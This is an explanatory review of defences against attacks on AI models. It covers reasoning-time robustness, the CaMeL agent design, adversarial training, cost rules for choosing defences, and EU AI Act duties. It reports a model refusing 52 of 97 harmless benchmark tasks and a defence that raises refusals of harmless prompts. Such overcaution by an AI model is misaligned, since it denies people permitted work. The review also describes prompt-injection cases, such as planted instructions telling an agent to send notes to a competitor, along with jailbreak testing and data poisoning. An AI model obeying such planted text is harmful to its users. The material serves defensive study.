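Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps take more time and computation. Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether longer reasoning alone would make two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for these tests. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. In most of these tests, attack success fell towards zero as reasoning time increased. (In a few it rose at first, apparently because the model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.)

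Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed for a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
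| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly doubled the attackers' work compared with the lowest. That would discourage a casual attacker, but someone willing to make 11 attempts may well make 23. The levels are settings rather than amounts of computation, so the table doesn't show how much more computation the defender used for each extra attempt the attackers needed.

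Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so this defence makes responses slower and more expensive but not less accurate. It helped little when the rule was unclear, for example when the information requested had both harmless and harmful uses. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but can't resolve vagueness in the law that way.

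Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller, openly available models more robust when it was hidden from attackers, but less robust when attackers could see it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, for instance after adversarial training. Extra reasoning therefore works better as a supplement to other defences than as a replacement.

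### Separating instructions from data

An agent that reads its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text can confuse the two. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two language models to keep them apart. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* how the method works. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Anna a summary of Monday's meeting notes.

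1. A "privileged" model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, gets a summary and sends it to Anna.
2. A "quarantined" model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of which values came from untrusted text, and checks each action against any security rules the designer has set.

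If someone plants an instruction in the notes to send them to a competitor, the program won't send them, because it has no step that does so. The planted text can still distort the summary or influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

The drawback of CaMeL is that its privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. If the notes contain only "see the other folder", an ordinary agent can look there, but CaMeL can do so only if the program allowed for it. A request such as "do what this file says" conflicts with the design altogether.

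Estimates of how much this reduces task completion vary widely. Most come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks involving email, banking, travel and Slack messaging. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Two later reruns found much lower task completion. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut attack success from 30.7% to zero, but also cut completed tasks from 63.5% to 30.0%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own design completed 59 but let a few attacks through. Both reruns come from developers of rival designs, who had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. Such effort matters, as when Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's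 output format because the privileged model must write its program before seeing any output.

Multi-CaMeL, developed by a team that includes one of CaMeL's designers, extends CaMeL to systems in which several agents share the work. Giving each agent its own CaMeL is not quite enough in such systems, because untrusted text can enter the request that one agent writes to another. Multi-CaMeL passes that text between agents through a separate channel. The team tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

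| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

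No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The two strongest models still completed about three quarters as many tasks as they did without it, while the other three completed between a quarter and just over a third as many. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the drop in performance modest for the strongest models, but GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points. On a second benchmark, which tests managing industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost only 8.0 points and Claude Fable 5 lost 20.5, so the loss doesn't depend on a model's ability alone.

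Claude Fable 5's figures are harder to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. That count presumably includes every task it refused in at least one of the three set-ups, since it completed 67 tasks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

The experiments also tested only CaMeL's separation of instructions from data, without its security rules. In reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL without the rules let through 138 of 141 attacks of one kind on one model. With the rules on, it blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

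Separation is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write programs with about 40 branches to cover what the screen might show. They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The protected agent completed 62 of 109 tasks that the undefended agent had apparently completed, counting a task if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, it completed only 31, or 28%.

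A single plan for the whole task may be the main problem. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that makes a new plan at each step, before it looks at untrusted content, and limits how much that content can influence its actions. On 400 web tasks without attacks, it completed 53.6%, compared with 55.1% for an undefended agent and 13.2% for a version of CaMeL adapted to computer use. Replanning at every step can use many more tokens, though. Foerster and colleagues reported a token overhead of 1.88 times for their single-plan agent and 29.6 times for a different design that replans at every step.

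Designers could instead ask the user to approve risky actions. But *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) warns that people who see too many security prompts start approving them without checking.

### Whether larger models resist better

Making a language model larger does not reliably protect it from adversarial inputs. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text. On film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest model in one family nearly every time, but the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference in a task that compared the lengths of words.

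Results from 2026 are similar. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that score the quality of answers, and found that the model with 3 billion weights was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness across 13 leading models. In the AgentDojo results above, the weakest model resisted attacks far better than GPT-4.1, perhaps because it often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The two newest models resisted best, but developers usually give such models safety training, so this isn't evidence that capability alone protects them.

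Increasing a model's size improves its robustness more when developers train it against attacks. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust, but used more computation overall because each example took more computation to process. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers blocked more jailbreaks at the same false alarm rate.

Attackers can also use more computation. At every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. This advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, very large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, but no model they tested had reached that point.

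### Whether adversarial training lowers general ability

Adversarially trained image models are typically several points less accurate on clean inputs. Howe and colleagues generally found no such loss in text models. In each round of training, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, while accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

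The tradeoff may be milder partly because the protection is narrower. For images, adversarial training searches for the worst change allowed, while Howe and colleagues trained their language models only on the kind of attack they had chosen. When they moved the attacker's text to a very different part of the prompt, models of every size failed to resist it reliably.

Accuracy on one classification task is also a poor measure of general ability. *AdvChain* (2025) tested general ability more directly, after training two reasoning models on examples in which hesitant reasoning is then corrected. Across three maths and coding tests, five of the six scores fell, by at most 2.0 points. The largest drop, from 51.3% to 49.3%, was on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 questions, where 2.0 points is less than one question. The models also refused fewer harmless requests than models with conventional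 safety training. These results are encouraging, but two fairly small models are not enough to establish that adversarial training reduces performance only slightly in language models generally.

Other defences can reduce performance more, and not always on the tests developers check first. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers. Scores for general knowledge and maths hardly changed, but the model did worse at coding and using tools, and its refusal rate for harmless prompts rose by 10 to 18 percentage points in two tests of excessive caution.

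### How fixed attacks hide the price

In a hypothetical example, a filter blocks 95% of a fixed set of jailbreaks and refuses 0.4% of harmless requests. Attackers then study the filter, and 40% of their new attempts get through. To block 95% again, the developer has to set a stricter threshold, and the filter now refuses 3% of harmless requests. In general, if nobody has tried hard to defeat a defence, its measured effect on performance understates how much performance the developer must give up to resist attackers who adapt.

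The results for the two versions of Anthropic's first classifiers are easy to misread because the versions were tested differently. Human testers spent thousands of hours on the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the version that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate faced only automated attacks. Even human testing can miss weaknesses. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, paid testers found no method that got fully detailed answers to every question from the third system in the table, but experts outside that programme found general methods, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

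Benchmarks for agents have the same weakness. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the AgentDojo experiment, so the table shows that CaMeL lowered its score by 20.6 points without making it more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to show how much protection CaMeL provides. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences that had reported attack success rates of zero, much as AutoAttack bypassed defences for image models.

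Tests on fixed tasks can also understate how much performance a defence sacrifices. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents in changing environments, where they can't rely on a simple plan. Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn, and attack success rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. The new tasks don't seem harder for every model, since an undefended GPT-4o completed around 50% on both benchmarks.

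CaMeL is less exposed to this problem because its guarantee that planted text can't add new actions follows from its design rather than from its results against past attacks. But the guarantee also depends on the interpreter's code, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current interpreter can miss some of the ways untrusted data affects a value.

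## How designers choose between performance and resistance

Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy by six points and raises robust accuracy by 75. Whether it is worth using depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose attackers alter a share q of a model's inputs, and every mistake costs the same. A defended model makes fewer mistakes on those inputs and more on the rest. It makes fewer overall when

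q × (attacked accuracy gained) > (1 − q) × (clean accuracy lost)

which is the same as

q > clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + attacked accuracy gained)

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best standard model has 99.5% clean accuracy. Bunzel doesn't report robust accuracy for standard models, but it is close to zero in other experiments, so this calculation assumes that the standard model fails under every attack. The robust model is then 5.9 points less accurate on clean inputs and 75.28 points more accurate on attacked ones, so the two models break even when 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or 7.3%, of inputs are attacked.

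Which model makes fewer mistakes depends on how many images attackers alter. If they alter 100 of 1,000 images, the standard model makes about 105 mistakes and the defended one about 82. If they alter only 50, the standard model makes about 55 and the defended one about 73.

The break-even share is higher on harder tasks, because defended models lose more clean accuracy there and gain less robust accuracy.

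| Setting | Clean accuracy lost | Attacked accuracy gained | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 4.0 | 87.3 | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 5.9 | 75.3 | 7.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 12.2 | 62.1 | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 21.0 | 44.8 | 31.9% |

These figures compare the most robust model in each setting with the best standard model. A designer who would otherwise use an average standard model gives up less accuracy by choosing the robust one. On ImageNet, the robust model is 3.8 points less accurate than the median standard model, so the break-even share falls from 16.4% to 5.8%.

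Mistakes rarely all cost the same. If a mistake on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the rule becomes

q > clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + k × attacked accuracy gained)

| Cost of a mistake on an attacked input | Break-even share, CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞) | Break-even share, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of an ordinary mistake | 44% | 66% |
| The same | 7.3% | 16.4% |
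| 10 times as much | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 100 times as much | 0.08% | 0.2% |

A bank that identifies customers by their faces might be near the bottom of the table, since letting in a thief does far more harm than asking an honest customer to try again. A spam filter might be near the top, because blocking an email that contains a real order could cost a lot of money, while disguised spam that gets through wastes a few seconds.

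The defence may also need more computing power. If running it on 100 inputs costs as much extra as one ordinary mistake, this adds one point to the top of the fraction. The CIFAR-10 threshold then rises from 7.3% to 8.5% if errors are equally costly.

Bunzel argues against merging clean and robust accuracy into one score because doing so hides information. For example, a plain average of the two is the model's accuracy if attackers altered half of its inputs, a share few designers would assume on purpose. Designers who use the expected-cost rule also merge the two accuracies, but they state the attack share and the relative costs openly, so others can dispute those values.

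### Attackers who respond to the defence

The rule treats q as fixed, but attackers may give up when a defence makes success harder. Suppose they alter 10% of the inputs to a standard CIFAR-10 model but only 2% once the designer installs the defended one. Mistakes per 1,000 images fall from about 105 to 68. A designer who then measured the attack share would find that it was 2%, well below the 7.3% threshold, and would conclude from the rule that the defence wasn't worthwhile. Removing it would bring the attackers back and increase mistakes again. The designer therefore needs to estimate how many attacks each model would attract, which is harder than counting attacks on the current model.

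Attackers may also try more than once. The defended CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images. If the results are independent, an attacker who needs only one success and can choose among many images has a 94% chance of succeeding within ten images. The defence makes this attacker work harder but probably doesn't prevent the harm, so the error rate per image exaggerates the defence's value.

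Attackers may also switch to changes that the defence doesn't cover. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that most published attacks compute gradients, which may not be how people attack real systems. If half of the attacks use methods that defeat both models, the defence gains half as much accuracy under attack, and the CIFAR-10 threshold rises from 7.3% to 13.6%.

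### Unknown attack rates

Designers seldom know q even approximately. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, point out that many AI risks have no base rates because they haven't yet materialised. Where incidents have occurred, their frequency and severity are not a good guide to future harm because AI systems are changing too quickly.

However, the designer only needs to know whether q is above or below the threshold, and a sample can sometimes show this. If someone checks 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and finds no attacks, q is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is enough to reject the CIFAR-10 defence when all mistakes are equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked input is 100 times as harmful as any other, the threshold is 0.08%, and showing that q is below it would take about 3,800 inputs without an attack.

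Such a check works only if the person can recognise an attack. Some changes to an image are invisible, although the model's wrong answer may reveal them. The sample also covers only the period it came from, so it would miss a new attack that spread the following week.

### Poisoned models fail all at once

For data poisoning, the designer needs to estimate the probability that the training set is poisoned, rather than a share of inputs. In an experiment by Tao, Feng and colleagues, where the poison was a random pattern for each class, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9.4 points when the training set was not poisoned and raised it by 74.5 points when it was. By the same formula, adversarial training is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 11%.

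If the chance of poisoning is about 11%, the defended and undefended models make the same number of mistakes on average, but the undefended model's worst case is much worse. Over 100,000 inputs, the defended model makes about 15,000 mistakes whether or not the data are poisoned. The undefended model makes about 5,400 if the data are clean and about 90,000 if they are poisoned. A company that could survive 15,000 mistakes but would go bankrupt after 90,000 should choose the defence even if the chance of poisoning is somewhat below 11%.

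The harm an attack does also depends on how quickly someone notices it. Users will soon abandon a model that gets 90% of its answers wrong, but a backdoor can go unnoticed until the attacker uses it. Every customer of that model has the same backdoor, so the attacker can target them all on the same day.

### Choosing for the worst case

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues describe accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. A designer who cares only about the worst case assumes that attackers alter every input, and chooses the model with the highest robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this designer would choose the defended model, even if nobody ever attacks it. The designer doesn't have to estimate q, but may give up more clean accuracy than they gain in robustness, as happened with the last increase in β in the TRADES experiments.

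Decision theorists also use a compromise called minimax regret. The designer sets an upper limit on q, the share of inputs that attackers alter, works out how much worse each model could do than the other, and picks the one with the smaller maximum shortfall. Suppose the designer of a CIFAR-10 classifier is sure that attackers will alter at most 10% of images. If there are no attacks, the defended model makes 5.9 more mistakes per 100 images than the standard one. If attacks reach 10%, the standard model makes 2.2 more than the defended one, so the designer should choose the standard model. With a limit of 20%, the standard model could make 10.3 more mistakes per 100 images, so the designer should choose the defended model.

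With two models, the choice changes when the limit on the attack share is twice the break-even share, or 14.5% for CIFAR-10 and 33% for ImageNet. This rule may be easier to apply than the expected-cost rule because designers can often say what attack share would be implausibly high even when they can't give the most likely one.

Average performance is a reasonable guide when a system makes many small decisions whose effects add up, such as sorting holiday photographs, but a poor one when a single failure could ruin the organisation or kill someone, because good results elsewhere can't make up for it.

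### Using different models for different inputs

A designer can use different models for different inputs. Suppose a company receives 9,000 images from its staff and 1,000 from strangers, and attackers have altered 0.1% of the staff's images and 30% of the strangers'. That is 3.1% of all the images, so the rule favours the standard CIFAR-10 model if the company can use only one. But it could send the staff's images to the standard model and the strangers' images to the defended one.

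| Choice | Mistakes in 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| Standard model for everyone | 357 |
| Defended model for everyone | 697 |
| Standard for staff, defended for strangers | 173 |

Choosing the model by sender halves mistakes compared with using the better model alone, but it gives attackers a reason to take over a staff account.

Choosing by content is harder, because the company would need a detector that recognises adversarial examples, and an attacker could target the detector. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a designer who could build a good detector would also know how to build a good robust classifier. MixedNUTS avoids choosing between the models by averaging their answers on every input.

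### Sending disagreements to people

Another option is to run both models and ask a person to decide whenever they disagree. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the standard model is wrong 0.5% of the time and the defended one 6.4%, so they disagree on between 5.9% and 6.9% of images. If an attacker alters an image so that only the standard model gets it wrong, the models disagree and a person reviews it. A wrong answer escapes review only if both models make the same mistake, which happens on at most 0.5% of ordinary images and at most about 25% of attacked ones.

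The company would have to pay people to check about one image in 15, almost all of them harmless. That rate of review may be affordable for loan applications but not for a website that receives millions of pictures a day. The reviewers may also start approving images without checking them, as people do with security prompts.

### Controlling who supplies data and who asks questions

A designer can also make attacks less common instead of making the model more resistant, which lowers q and may leave clean accuracy unchanged.

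For poisoning, this means controlling the training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model, because many datasets are lists of links to files on other people's servers. Whoever controls a server can replace a file after the list is published. Vassilev and colleagues recommend cryptographic checks of origin and integrity. For example, the dataset's makers can publish a short fingerprint of each file, and a developer can discard any download that doesn't match. This check can't detect files that were already poisoned when the makers took the fingerprints.

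Designers can also limit how much data each contributor adds. If each account can add at most five documents, an attacker who wants to plant 250 needs 50 accounts. But the limit would exclude genuine material from the most active contributors, including some of the rare examples that help accuracy.

Similar limits can make it harder to find adversarial inputs. Many attacks repeatedly change an input and observe how the model's output changes. Vassilev and colleagues list several ways to hinder them, such as capping the number of queries, withholding exact probabilities, checking users' identities and banning attackers. They warn that some of these restrictions also hinder legitimate uses. Restricting queries does little against an attacker who has a similar model and can prepare the attack on it.

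For language models, Vassilev and colleagues also suggest assuming that some attacks will succeed and designing the rest of the system to limit the damage. An agent that can prepare payments but not send them may still obey a planted instruction, but the mistake does much less harm. This lowers k in the expected-cost rule, so a less robust model may be good enough.

### What practitioners worry about

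Surveys suggest that few organisations make these calculations. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations (in some, one person did both jobs). Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems against attack. All 28 called the security of these systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

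When 28 organisations were asked which attack would harm them most, ten chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, even though much of the research on accuracy and robustness has focused on adversarial examples. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people chose poisoning because they remembered what happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Many security analysts also assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already protected against such attacks. Most of the organisations were in fields such as cybersecurity, banking and healthcare, so an average company was probably even less prepared.

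Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners. Some reported evasion or poisoning attacks on their own systems, but ordinary security problems such as stolen access were a larger concern. Organisations that had experienced or expected attacks tended to have more defences. Respondents who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often did so because of how they used the model. For example, an attacker can't easily alter the input to a model that reads only a factory's own sensors. In terms of the rule, these respondents judged q to be close to zero, which may be reasonable.

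Evidence from more recent surveys is thin. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023. They report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But they ran six tests, and the results for security would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Grosse and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a much larger sample, in which people who knew more about these attacks worried more about them.

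Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies in 2026. Of the 100 largest, 15 acknowledged that attackers could exploit weaknesses in AI systems, as did an estimated 2.4% of the largest 1,000. Among the top 100, 35 mentioned the use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks. These figures measure only what companies disclose, and a company may protect its models without saying so in public. Seventy-one of the top 100 reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to show which risk it addressed.

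### Which attacks happen in practice

None of these studies measures the share of inputs that attackers alter. Grosse and colleagues conclude that attacks on machine learning happen but are less common than other security incidents. Their conclusion depends on what respondents noticed, so it leaves out successful attacks that organisations didn't recognise. Fewer than a third of the respondents said they knew much about attacks on machine learning.

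Researchers came closer to a measurement when they found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 phishing-page samples, or 2.2%. The detector had marked all 4,600 pages as uncertain, so the figure doesn't apply to its ordinary traffic. It also leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely. A defence trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would not necessarily have stopped the simple edits the attackers used.

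For most systems, the published evidence is therefore too weak to provide a value for q in the rule. A designer would do better to inspect the system's own inputs and consider who would gain from fooling it.

### What NIST recommends

The NIST report is a non-binding guide to terminology, and Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out how organisations should decide which AI systems to build and use given these attacks. But they recommend that researchers measure accuracy, robustness and other qualities together for each new defence, and plot the results to show the trade-offs. They also want researchers to try to break their own defences, because new ones often look strong until someone tries an unforeseen attack.

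In 2025 slides, Vassilev, the report's lead author, calls it "impossible" to maximise accuracy and robustness together. This claim is stronger than the report's wording, and nobody has proved it for real photographs or text.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will make resistance to attack a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum accuracy, either on clean inputs or under attack.

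The EU AI Act uses some of these words differently from researchers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that "robustness" in Article 15 covers accidental errors and faults, while "cybersecurity" covers deliberate attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues think the standard for attacks may be slightly lower because providers have less control over them.

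Article 9 also lets providers balance the Act's requirements against one another and accept some remaining risk. Nolte and colleagues say the right level depends on the system's purpose and the current state of the art. A calculation like the expected-cost rule could help justify a provider's choice, but it would have to include harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A lender that counted only its own losses, for example, might decide that wrongly refusing applicants costs it very little.

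Providers will also need to know how to measure robustness. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often compare a model's accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs, and treat a smaller difference as better. By that measure, a model with 50% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 49% on altered ones would beat the best CIFAR-10 model, which has 93.6% and 75.28%. They call for technical standards to settle such questions.

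The draft standard prEN 18282 covers technical and organisational measures for the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. This is broader than Article 15, which mentions only technical solutions against attacks. According to StandICT.eu, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for decisions about these measures. The German standards body DIN published the draft in May 2026 for comments until mid-July (DIN, 2026). If the European Commission accepts a standard, providers who follow it can presume that they comply with the requirements it covers.

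The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 15, partly because the standards were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
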